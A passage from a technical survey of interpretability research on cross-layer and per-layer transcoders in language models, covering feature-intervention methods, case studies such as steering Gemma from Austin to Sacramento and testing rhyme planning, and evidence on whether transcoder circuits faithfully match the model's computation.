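PLTs become more attractive for a model without a published CLT, because they can be trained one layer at a time. For a model the size of Llama 3.2 1B, a PLT with 32,768 features has about 134 million weights. These weights and their running averages take about 1.3 GB of memory, compared with 102 GB for a CLT of the same width, so one ordinary GPU is enough. The results on GPT-2 and Llama suggest that the resulting graphs will be somewhat worse than a CLT's but still useful. Adding a skip connection is worthwhile for preserving the model's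 output, but for circuits it should be tested against a plain PLT first.

PLTs are also better suited to questions about particular layers. Finding out whether layer 12 restores a concept or computes it for the first time requires a separate account of each layer, and a CLT feature that writes to ten layers merges those contributions. The seven-step Copenhagen chain, though a nuisance in explaining why the model answered "Denmark", is the relevant evidence for how the model keeps "Copenhagen" strong enough for later layers to read.

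## Testing circuits by changing features, with results from small models

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may reach the same output by other steps. A path in the graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing features in the original model and observing the effects. If a graph has a strong edge from a Texas feature to a feature that promotes "Austin", weakening the first should weaken the second and make "Austin" less likely. Ameisen and colleagues ran such tests on a range of prompts. The direction of the effects generally matched their graphs, with some deviations.

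### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

To change a feature, a researcher multiplies its activation by a factor $M$. Setting $M$ to 0 switches the feature off, 2 doubles it, and a negative value reverses its normal contribution. For a PLT feature with activation $a$ and decoder vector $d$, this means adding $(M-1)\,a\,d$ to the output of one MLP layer, then running the rest of the model.

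A CLT feature has decoder vectors for many layers, and adding all of them can count the same effect twice. In the three-layer example, feature $s$ contributes $(1, 0)$ at layer 1 and $(0, 2)$ at layer 2. Suppose the second MLP layer writes $(0, 2)$ only because it reads the $(1, 0)$ from layer 1. If a researcher switches $s$ off by subtracting $(1, 0)$, the second layer stops writing $(0, 2)$, so subtracting $(0, 2)$ as well removes it a second time. Feature $t$ in layer 3 had a pre-activation of 3, of which 2.5 came from $s$, so it should fall to 0.5. With the double subtraction it falls to −1.5, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that $t$ cannot be active without $s$.

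Constrained patching avoids this. The researcher chooses a range of layers, holds the MLP outputs in that range at the values recorded in an ordinary run, and adds only the change in the feature:

$$y^{l}_{\text{new}} = y^{l} + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{\text{dec},s}^{\,l_s \to l} \qquad \text{for each layer } l \text{ in the range.}$$

Here $y^l$ is the recorded output. After the range, the model's own MLP layers run normally on the changed stream. In the example, a range covering layers 1 and 2 gives $t$ the correct value of 0.5.

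MLP layers inside the chosen range cannot react to the change, so the range has to end before the layers whose reaction the researcher wants to observe. If it ends too early, it leaves out the feature's later decoders, and the model's own later layers have to produce their effects. The best endpoint is not obvious in advance, and some researchers try several.

Iterative patching recomputes the feature activations at each layer from the changed residual stream and includes any differences before moving to the next layer. This captures indirect effects that constrained patching blocks within its range. However, the CLT has to process streams unlike those it was trained on, so its errors can build up. Direct-effects patching freezes all other features, which leaves only the changed feature's direct effect on the output. Hanna and colleagues report that circuit-tracer offers all three methods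 and uses iterative patching by default.

Researchers often use multipliers well below 0 or well above 1. One likely reason is that a supernode rarely contains every feature for a concept, and error nodes may carry part of it too, so switching off the known features leaves some of the concept in place. Strong changes make effects easier to see, but they push the model into states it would not reach by itself. They therefore show that a group of features can control an answer, but not that those features normally do.

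### From Austin to Sacramento

The standard example is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Hanna and colleagues found a group of Texas features in Gemma 2 2B's graph for this prompt, and a group of California features in the graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.

They then ran the Dallas prompt with the Texas features multiplied by −4 and the California features set to 10 times their original value. The original value presumably comes from the Oakland prompt, since the California features should be inactive on the Dallas prompt. They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the changed features to have an effect.

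| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 0.303 |
| San | not in the top five | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The switch to "Sacramento" is much better evidence than the drop in the probability of "Austin", because almost any damage to the model could make "Austin" less likely but would not produce the capital of California. "San" also fits, since it is probably the start of a Californian city's name.

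The test does not establish that the model needs the Texas step to reach the answer. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe Gemma's graph for a similar prompt as having both the Texas step and "shortcut" paths directly from Dallas to Austin. A factor of −4 cannot separate the two, because Texas features that write the opposite of their usual vectors may also cancel what the shortcut contributes. Setting the Texas features to zero would be more informative, because the probability remaining on "Austin" would roughly measure how much the model can do without them.

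The Neuronpedia graph that Hanna and colleagues link to comes from PLTs, not from the CLT they say they used. The probabilities probably do come from the CLT, judging by the intervention's layer range of 16 to 21. In the linked graph, the six Texas features lie in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20. PLT features in layers 4, 7 and 14 write nothing to layers 16 to 21, so changing them there would do nothing, whereas CLT features in those early layers could still write to the whole range. Anyone who wants to see the CLT's version of the circuit has to generate it. The probabilities are also for a slightly different wording of the prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

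Birardi and Paulo used the same CLT for the state swaps described earlier. Changing the city, state and capital features together worked best for only 15% of pairs. The best combination depended mostly on the target state, so Gemma may not store every capital in the same way. A few states, including Nevada, Maine and Vermont, hardly ever worked as targets. Birardi and Paulo suggest this is because Gemma gives those capitals a low probability even without steering.

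Attention patterns were free to change during the interventions, which makes the successes more convincing. When attention is frozen, the arithmetic of the frozen model guarantees some of the effect.

### Single features and groups

Changing only one feature is usually not enough. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) looked for the features behind a fact in Gemma 2 2B by altering the fact. They used MEMIT, which makes a small change to a model's weights, to move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They then built graphs for the original and altered models with the same 426,000-feature CLT and compared the graphs. Features that appeared after the edit are candidates for representing Rome, and those that disappeared are candidates for Paris.

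The researchers tested the candidate features by changing them in the unaltered model with constrained patching. Changing a single feature rarely had much effect, because the CLT splits a concept among several features, but changing groups of features had a much larger effect. Across 24 edited facts, changing the top 5% of the appearing features raised the new answer's score by 9.98 relative to the average token. Changing an equally large set of the graph's most influential features raised it by 5.90.

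Comparing the graphs offered no real advantage for removing the old answer. Changing the disappearing features lowered its score by 42.4, and changing the most influential features lowered it by 41.3. A researcher who only wants to find features that support the current answer can therefore rank them by influence, which needs no edit. All of these figures are upper estimates because they use the strength and layer range that worked best for each set. A drop of 42 is also far more than is needed to eliminate an answer, which suggests that the changes pushed the model well outside its normal states.

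The experiment also measured how well a CLT works after its underlying model is changed. On prompts about the altered fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the completeness score by about 0.06. On prompts about related facts that the edit did not change, neither score moved appreciably. Someone who applies a base model's CLT to a fine-tuned version may therefore get a graph that looks fine on most prompts but is poor on the behaviour that fine-tuning changed. Training the CLT further on general text from the altered model did not restore the score.

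### Clause boundaries in Llama 3.2 1B

The best-known circuit in Llama 3.2 1B concerns grammar. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" has two readings. In the first, "the file" is the object of "changed", and a new clause follows, such as "he was arrested". In the second, the clause ends at "changed", and "the file" is the subject of the next clause, as in "the file was discarded". A model has to favour one reading to continue the sentence.

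Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Llama has features for "this token ends a clause" and "this token is a sentence's subject", and that Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller found these features decide between two readings of an ambiguous sentence fragment. Changing the features made the model continue the fragment differently. The report gives no success rates and does not name the dictionary used. The result probably rests on PLTs, since circuit-tracer's first release supported only those. Before citing it as a CLT finding, researchers would need to check whether the published CLT has the same features.

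### Switching languages

Features that represent a text's language are good candidates for testing because the effect of changing them is easy to see. Hanna and colleagues used Gemma Scope's PLTs on a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, which Gemma 2 2B normally completes in Spanish. They set a group of Spanish features to −2 times their usual value at every position while the model wrote. Gemma switched to English but kept writing about basketball, which suggests that it represents topic and language partly separately.

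Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, studied the same question with CLTs. They trained small GPT-2-style models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and trained CLTs for each. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

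$$H(f) = -\sum_{l} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f),$$

where $p_l(f)$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language $l$. After rescaling, a feature active only on French scores 0 and one equally active on all five languages scores 1.

The scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. This pattern held in Llama 3.2 1B and for every mixture in the 12-layer models, including one with no English, but not in models with four layers. The likely explanation is that the middle layers work with shared concepts, and the late layers turn the result into a particular language.

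The late layers contain a few features that are active on at least half of all tokens in one language. Harrasse and colleagues set these to zero and added the corresponding features of another language, using activations from a translated prompt. The model then ranked the correct word in the new language substantially higher, but usually ranked it first only after they changed more features or searched over strengths. These late features therefore only partly determine the output language.

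### A mechanism known from neurons

Researchers can also test a CLT on a behaviour they have already explained by other means. On a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two co-authors traced this to MLP neurons that suppress endings below the starting year and promote those above it.

Goodfire trained a ReLU CLT for GPT-2 on 100 million tokens, with 49,152 features in each of the 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. On average, 79 features were active per token. The CLT's token accuracy was 59%, presumably the share of tokens on which the replacement model predicts the same next token as GPT-2. Goodfire built a graph for the 1711 prompt and collected the 16 features with the strongest effect on each of the ten most likely answers. It then calculated each feature's effect on every possible ending, for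 every starting year from the 1700s.

They found features that promote later years, but few of them resemble the 2023 neurons:

| Feature | Starting years on which it is active | Endings it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | No clear dependence | Above 12, most strongly above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | Roughly 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers, which is often wrong |
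| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers |

The effect of a neuron in the 2023 study changes with the starting year. Some CLT features, like the layer 8 feature described earlier (425104 in the table), promote large numbers regardless of the starting year, which is right more often than not. Others cover a narrow range of years, like the lookup-table features for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model gets the correct answer by adding up many such partial rules.

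The parity feature, 399423, was the most surprising. It raises even endings and lowers odd ones when the starting year is odd, and it ranked sixth of 146 features by its effect on the answer "20". In its strongest example texts, which have nothing to do with numbers, it is active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as on "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites, of which odd and even are one case. This could explain why it is active on the prompt even though it has no use for comparing numbers.

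These results come from the features' weights and activations, and Goodfire did not intervene on any of the features. If the parity interpretation is right, switching the feature off should make odd endings more likely after an odd starting year, while leaving the preference for later years intact. Nobody appears to have tested this.

It is also unclear which of the two accounts is closer to what GPT-2 computes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues attribute the narrow features to sparse training, which favours features that are rarely active. The choice of prompt also matters, because the 2023 study combined evidence from many prompts, while Goodfire selected features from one. That prompt described a war that began in 1750, so a feature that is active only after 11 could not have been selected. Averaging over starting years might give a result closer to the one for neurons.

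### Planning a word in advance

Researchers have also used small models to test whether language models plan. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme word before it writes the line ending in that word. Features for the rhyme word were active on the newline before the line, and replacing them there with features for another word changed how the line ended.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Birardi and Paulo describe it as a study with CLTs, but it used PLTs. Hanna and Ameisen call a behaviour planning only if the model has a representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word later, and the same representation shapes the words in between. The second condition excludes many apparent cases. For example, a model may represent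 "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but it would write "is" next in any case.

The simplest test uses a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-weight model reliably chose "an" when the planned word required it. In that model's graphs, features for "accountant" fed into features that promote "an".

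Setting the planning features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying its planning features by five often corrected the mistake, including in the 4- and 8-billion-weight models, while multiplying random features by five did not help. Direct-effects patching had a much smaller effect. The "accountant" features therefore work largely through the later features for "an", consistent with the graph, rather than directly through their own vectors. On rhyming couplets, even the largest models seldom planned far ahead.

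Results for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at first seemed to conflict with this. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) used the published CLTs to steer four-line poems that lacked only their last word. In one poem, where the natural rhyme was with "about", Jacopin pushed the features for that rhyme to negative values and added a feature for "around", at one token position at a time. The probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.457 at the final position but barely changed at every other position. In Llama, a similar change raised the probability of "that" to 0.777.

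The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the planning result. A July 2026 note withdrew that part of the claim because the position that mattered was the last token before the answer, not the newline a line earlier. Intervening on that last token can directly affect the next word, so it can work even if the model has not planned ahead.

Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) then tested the planning claim much more thoroughly. The first check was whether random features also have their strongest effect at the final position. They do. Random CLT features nearly always raised their own favourite word most at that position, but by far less than the rhyme features did:

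| Model | "Around" or "that", no change | Rhyme feature, best strength | Best result for any random feature or direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.00000005 | 0.482 | 0.000004 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000001 | 0.853 | 0.003 |

So the rhyme features have a real and specific effect, but the position of the effect is no evidence of a plan.

The second check showed that the model wasn't using these features, since both the features Jacopin suppressed and the one added were inactive at the final token. Pushing an inactive feature to a negative value adds a new vector to the model's computation without removing anything from it. An earlier analysis had found the features active only because the program read the residual stream after the MLP layer, while these CLTs take the stream before it as input. This mistake is easy to make with a downloaded CLT, and checking that the CLT reconstructs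 the MLP outputs well would catch it.

Next, Jacopin let the models write the whole last line and intervened on the newline before it, as in the Claude experiment. In Gemma, 703 of 720 lines began with the added word, but only 38 ended in the new rhyme group, compared with 21 without the intervention. Most of that difference disappeared when Jacopin excluded lines that ended on the added word itself. In Llama, 4 of 540 lines ended in the new rhyme group, compared with none without the intervention. In the Claude experiment, Anthropic's researchers had changed the ending in 70% of their 25 poems.

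These tests depend on finding the right features. Jacopin searched for CLT features whose decoder vectors point towards rhyming words, which favours features that promote a word immediately. The tests would therefore miss a plan held in other features, so the last experiment used no CLT. Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the whole residual stream at the newline from one into the other, at every layer. Gemma then followed the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment could have detected a change in as few as 1.4% of lines.

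These results make it unlikely that Gemma 2 2B plans its rhymes at the newline the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The evidence for Llama is weaker, because it rhymes too rarely for the copying test. In *Where’s the Plan?*, Ma and Rui reached a similar result for other models without using transcoders. They could read the upcoming rhyme from the residual stream at the end of the previous line in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, and more easily in larger ones. But altering that information showed that only Gemma 3 27B relied on it.

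Jacopin also found that the best strength for steering with CLTs varied from 1 to 25 between combinations of model, CLT and rhyme. On one Qwen3 model, choosing a different feature for the same rhyme changed the increase in probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Even the larger increase only raised the word's probability to 0.009, so a ratio alone is weak evidence of whether the model's text would change.

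A remaining test is to trace back from a completed rhyme using an attribution graph. This would find the features that the model used, including any on the newline that do not point towards a rhyming word. Jacopin searched decoder vectors instead because, according to the paper, no tool could build attribution graphs for these CLTs on consumer hardware. However, circuit-tracer supports them, and the smaller Gemma CLT should fit on a 16 GB card like the one Jacopin used.

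## Whether the circuits match what the model does

Each intervention in the previous section tests one path in one graph. How far a researcher can trust a CLT's untested circuits depends on whether the CLT gives the same outputs as the model and reaches them by the same steps. Reconstruction error and the share of matching next tokens measure only the outputs. Agreement in the steps is called mechanistic faithfulness, and a CLT with no reconstruction error could still lack it. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list in different ways. A difference in steps matters most on unusual inputs, where two methods that agreed on the training data may give different answers.

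### Predicted and observed effects

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict the effects of switching off a feature. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn, using constrained patching over the feature's own layer and the next two. They compared the change in each downstream feature with the influence the graph assigned to that pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the model's output better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

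The correlation is easier to achieve than it sounds because it ignores signs, so a graph that swapped promotion and suppression could score just as well. Freezing attention also guarantees part of the agreement, so only the effects that pass through other features test whether the model works as the graph describes.

In a second experiment, Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. They made the same change in both, for example by altering one feature, and compared the resulting changes in the residual stream at each later layer. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the original model's change, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so nearly all the error at that layer is in the direction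 of the change rather than its size.

The errors grow over later layers, with the direction drifting gradually and the size sometimes becoming badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect frozen normalisation is the cause, because the original model rescales the stream after a change and the local replacement model does not. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so a user who switches to the larger Gemma CLT should expect better reconstruction but not necessarily more faithful circuits.

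Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) did not clearly improve on cross-layer transcoders. Their cosine similarities were about the same. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs the errors then grew slightly faster in later layers.

### How a dictionary can learn the wrong steps

Olah shows that a transcoder can be unfaithful even when it replaces a single layer. The layer in this example returns the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number to compute $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these neurons.

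Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was one fixed input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed an extra feature that was active on this input and produced the whole answer. The ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they were inactive on it. The model does not treat this input specially, so the transcoder memorised something the model did not. It did this because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. More repetition and a stronger penalty both make such features more likely.

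Olah expects the damage to be limited, because each transcoder has to predict the model's true next state in a single nonlinear step. That argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A per-layer transcoder for layer 8 has to predict that layer's output from its true input. A CLT feature in layer 1 can help predict the output of layer 16, and the training loss doesn't require it to track what the model computes in the layers between.

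### Two steps reduced to one

Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small model to show this problem. It has two MLP layers, no attention, and weights set by hand, so its circuit is known exactly. The inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 (true) or −1 (false), and the model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer computes

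$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and the second layer combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

For $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$ and $d=-1$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i = 1$ and the answer is true. If only one XOR holds, the four intermediate values add up to 1 and $i$ is 0.

Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure, none of its second-layer features ever activated. The reconstruction used only eight first-layer features. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each activate when a particular XOR is false, and cancel the corresponding intermediate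 values.

A single feature can do this if, for example, its pre-activation is $a-b+c-d$. That equals 4 on the input above and at most 2 on every other input, so with a threshold of 3 the feature activates only on that input. One decoder vector then writes $e$ and $g$ to the first layer's output, and another writes $i$ to the second layer's. An attribution graph would show the answer coming straight from the inputs and would not show that the model computes $i$ from $e$ and $g$. But cutting the connection between the model's two layers destroys the answer. PLTs trained on the same data also reconstructed everything, but their second-layer features take only the intermediate values as input, as the model's second layer does.

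The toy model gives less clear evidence about why the CLT learns the shortcut. On a true input, one feature replaces three active neurons. Over all 16 inputs, though, the CLT averages about two active features, while the model averages only 1.25 active neurons. This comparison is rough because Lange and colleagues standardised the outputs, so the CLT probably has to produce nonzero outputs even where the model's values are zero. The example is good evidence that training can find a shortcut, but the claim that training favours shortcuts depends more on how heavily training penalises decoders.

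### Why extra decoders are cheap

The sparsity penalty described earlier depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes vectors of length $r$ to $N$ layers, the joined length is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \cdots + r^2} = r\sqrt{N}.$$

If $N$ separate features each write to one layer, their lengths add up to $rN$. For the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the total length is $4r$ for the single feature and $16r$ for the separate ones. The gap widens once the tanh penalty levels off, when the penalty is about $\lambda$ for the single feature and $16\lambda$ for the separate ones.

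The discount rewards a CLT for merging repeated amplification, but it applies equally when an early feature predicts the result of a later step that would otherwise need its own feature.

One objection is that shortcuts usually need many more features, since a lookup table has an entry for every combination of inputs. The sparsity penalty allows this because it counts only active features, but the size of the dictionary limits it. Four features cover all the true cases in the toy model, but no CLT could have a feature for every sentence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for many real computations, which could push a CLT towards the model's actual steps.

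### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

If the argument is right, CLTs trained on real language models should have a larger share of their active features in early layers than PLTs do. Lange and colleagues trained both on GPT-2 small with 100 million tokens, 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs had similar numbers in every layer, even though the researchers trained them together with one summed loss.

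They then built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B with Hanna and Piotrowski's published CLT and with Google's Gemma Scope PLTs. For each graph, they summed the positive edges leaving each layer's features. Nearly all of the CLT's total came from layers 0 and 1, while the PLTs' total was spread fairly evenly across layers. The number of prompts is 60 in the paper's text but 45 in its figure, and neither is large.

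Both results fit the theory, but they do not show that the CLT skips steps. A CLT should have more activity in early layers even when it works as intended, because it merges repeated features into the layer where a concept first appears. Early features can also have edges to more downstream features than late ones, because more layers follow them. A researcher has to look at particular steps to tell proper merging from skipping.

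The concentration in early layers seems not to be universal, since it is much weaker in the larger Qwen3-8B than in the GPT-2 experiment. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B that can choose how to divide its active features among the layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 active features, almost as many as the 14.4 of layer 16, although layer 3 is much easier to reconstruct. They link this to the finding by Lange and colleagues that a CLT feature can write to many layers but counts only once towards sparsity. From layer 5 to layer 27, however, the number of active features closely followed the difficulty of each layer, with a correlation of 0.85. Their JumpReLU CLT also peaked in layer 16.

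Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for related signs in the weights of the published CLT for Llama 3.2 1B and the smaller published CLT for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they calculated the share of its decoders' total squared length that comes from decoders to later layers. The decoders of feature $s$ in the three-layer example have squared lengths of 0.25, 1 and 0.0625, so its share is $1.0625/1.3125$, or 81%. They compared this share with how closely the feature's encoder matches a single neuron in its layer.

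The two were negatively correlated in every layer, with coefficients between −0.59 and −0.93. Features without a matching neuron generally had shares above 80%, while late layers contained a separate group of neuron-like features with shares of around 50%. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But faithful connections could also produce this pattern, because a concept that several layers build together would not match any single neuron, and its feature ought to write to many layers.

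### The MIT licence

The clearest disagreement between the two kinds of transcoder concerns a memorised text, the MIT licence, a short software licence that appears in a very large number of code repositories. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues wanted to know whether the model only recalls the licence or also uses its general knowledge of grammar.

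In the PLT graph, two groups of late features work together at the word "or". One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "move". The first group gets its input from features for "and/or" constructions and software licences, and some directly from words in the licence. On this reading, Gemma always applies its general grammar, and memorisation adds a correction that picks out the exact word.

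The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes "sell" and its variants, and another that is active on the commas in the list. But these connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify particular tokens or are active on most text. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group, so the CLT graph, taken literally, describes pure memorisation.

They then tested whether the present-tense features are real. A language model wrote 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Setting the features to −0.7 times their normal activation changed Gemma's prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence, the same change made Gemma predict words such as "publishing" and "licensing".

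These tests show that Gemma represents the pattern outside the MIT licence and that the features can change the form of the next verb. The tests are weaker evidence of how Gemma normally produces "sell" in the licence. The features are in layer 22 and layer 25, which is the last layer, so they act on the output almost directly.

### Could the CLT be right?

Lange and colleagues point out that nobody knows Gemma's true circuit here. The model may use a shallow lookup for text it has seen thousands of times, in which case the cross-layer transcoder's circuit is correct and the per-layer transcoders' circuit has an extra step.

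PLTs are not reliable enough to settle the matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared a PLT with the real MLP layer by their Jacobians, which describe how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Almost all of it came from features that closely match single neurons. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own and varied more between training runs. For the licence, it would help to know whether the present-tense features match single neurons, because if they do, they are much less likely to be artefacts of PLT training.

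The comparison between the transcoders is also uneven, because different groups trained them, probably on different text, and they have different numbers of features. The CLT may therefore lack a present-tense feature for reasons unrelated to its design. In discussing the work, Lange mentioned that CLTs also do badly on memorised sequences, which the group could not explain either. If the CLT reconstructs the licence poorly, the missing step may be in its error nodes rather than its early features. The size of the error nodes on "or" would help to decide this.

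Other researchers accept that the CLT's steps may differ from the model's but care only if this leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. In the toy model, the difference can lead to wrong predictions outside the CLT's training data. If the inputs shrink to $a=0.8$, $b=-0.8$, $c=0.8$ and $d=-0.8$, the model computes $e=g=0.6$ and $i=0.2$. The shortcut feature described above has a pre-activation of 3.2, which is still over its threshold. If its decoder gives the correct $i=1$ at an activation of 4, it now gives $i=0.8$, four times the model's answer.

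Lange would not consider even agreement on new inputs enough, and gives the example of two models that both multiply perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Agreement on a wide range of new inputs is enough for predicting what a model will do, but finding out whether it works through a problem or recalls the answer requires the steps to match.

### Proposed fixes

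Lange and colleagues thought the most promising fix was to change the penalty. Training would add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of measuring the length of the vectors joined together, so $N$ equal decoders would count $N$ times as much as one, rather than $\sqrt{N}$ times. Jakob Hansen tried this while training CLTs for Qwen3 and saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. The change also made the tanh penalty harder to tune, because decoder lengths varied more.

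The shape of tanh may explain why so little changed. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and four decoder vectors of length 0.5. With $c=4$, the original penalty is $\lambda\tanh(4 \times 1 \times 2)$ and the modified one is $\lambda\tanh(4 \times 2 \times 2)$. Both are almost exactly $\lambda$, so extra decoders would still add almost nothing to the penalty for any clearly active feature. To change this, training would have to apply tanh to each layer's contribution separately, which would raise the penalty in this example to about $4\lambda$. But this would also penalise the legitimate merging that makes CLT graphs short.

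Another option is the windowed design described earlier, in which features write only to nearby layers. This would prevent a layer 1 feature from writing directly to layer 20, but it would still allow shortcuts within the window. The toy model has only two layers, so even a two-layer window would leave its shortcut intact. There appear to be no published tests of whether windowed CLTs give more faithful circuits.

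A CLT could also have a fixed number of active features in every layer. Zhuo and colleagues trained one as a baseline, and its replacement score was 0.577, compared with 0.617 for a version in which the number could vary by layer. The lower score could mean that the CLT is worse or that it includes more of the model's real steps, since a CLT that skips steps has shorter paths, which lose less influence to error nodes. A fixed number also does not ensure that a layer's features represent the right steps.

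Two other proposals try directly to make the transcoder's mechanism match the model's. Olah added a term to the loss that penalises differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's. In the absolute-value example, this removed the memorising feature but left some other features slightly distorted. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialised PLT features with the directions of the model's neurons instead of random ones. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoder resembles a neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Neither group has applied its method to CLTs, where a feature that writes to many layers has no single neuron to match.

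### Checks for a downloaded CLT

Someone using a published CLT cannot change its training, but can find out where its circuits are least reliable. The first step is to confirm that the code uses the CLT correctly. For example, Hanna and colleagues list the Llama CLT as ReLU, while Shabalin and Piotrowski describe it as JumpReLU. If the weight files contain thresholds, applying plain ReLU would activate too many features and distort every later check.

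The next step is to count the active features in each layer on the prompts of interest, for both the CLT and PLTs of the same model. Lange and colleagues consider it a strong warning sign if a layer has almost no active CLT features but clearly active neurons. If removing that layer's MLP output changes the model's answer, the layer does something that the graph attributes to earlier features. A high replacement score doesn't rule this out, because skipping steps can raise it.

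Tracing the same prompt with PLTs is also worthwhile, because a step that appears only in the PLT graph may be one the CLT has skipped. Agreement between the two graphs is encouraging but not conclusive, because both kinds of transcoder can memorise repeated text.

Constrained patching can test whether an important feature that writes to many layers merges separate steps. The researcher removes only what the feature writes to its own layer and lets all later MLP layers run normally. If the later layers build the concept in parallel from the same input, their contributions should stay about the same. If their contributions shrink, the later layers depend on the first one, and the CLT has merged a sequence into one feature.

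Decoder vectors that point the same way then suggest that the sequence was amplification, which is usually harmless to leave out, while vectors at right angles suggest that the later layer computed something new. Feature $s$ in the earlier double-counting example is a case of the second kind, since the graph would show one feature where the model takes two steps.

Changing the prompt can test the explanation as a whole. If Gemma only recalls the MIT licence, replacing the licence's verbs with others should remove the preference for another present-tense verb. If Gemma also uses general grammar, "sell" should become less likely while other present-tense verbs remain likely. This test needs only the model's output probabilities, so errors in the CLT and the PLTs cannot affect it.
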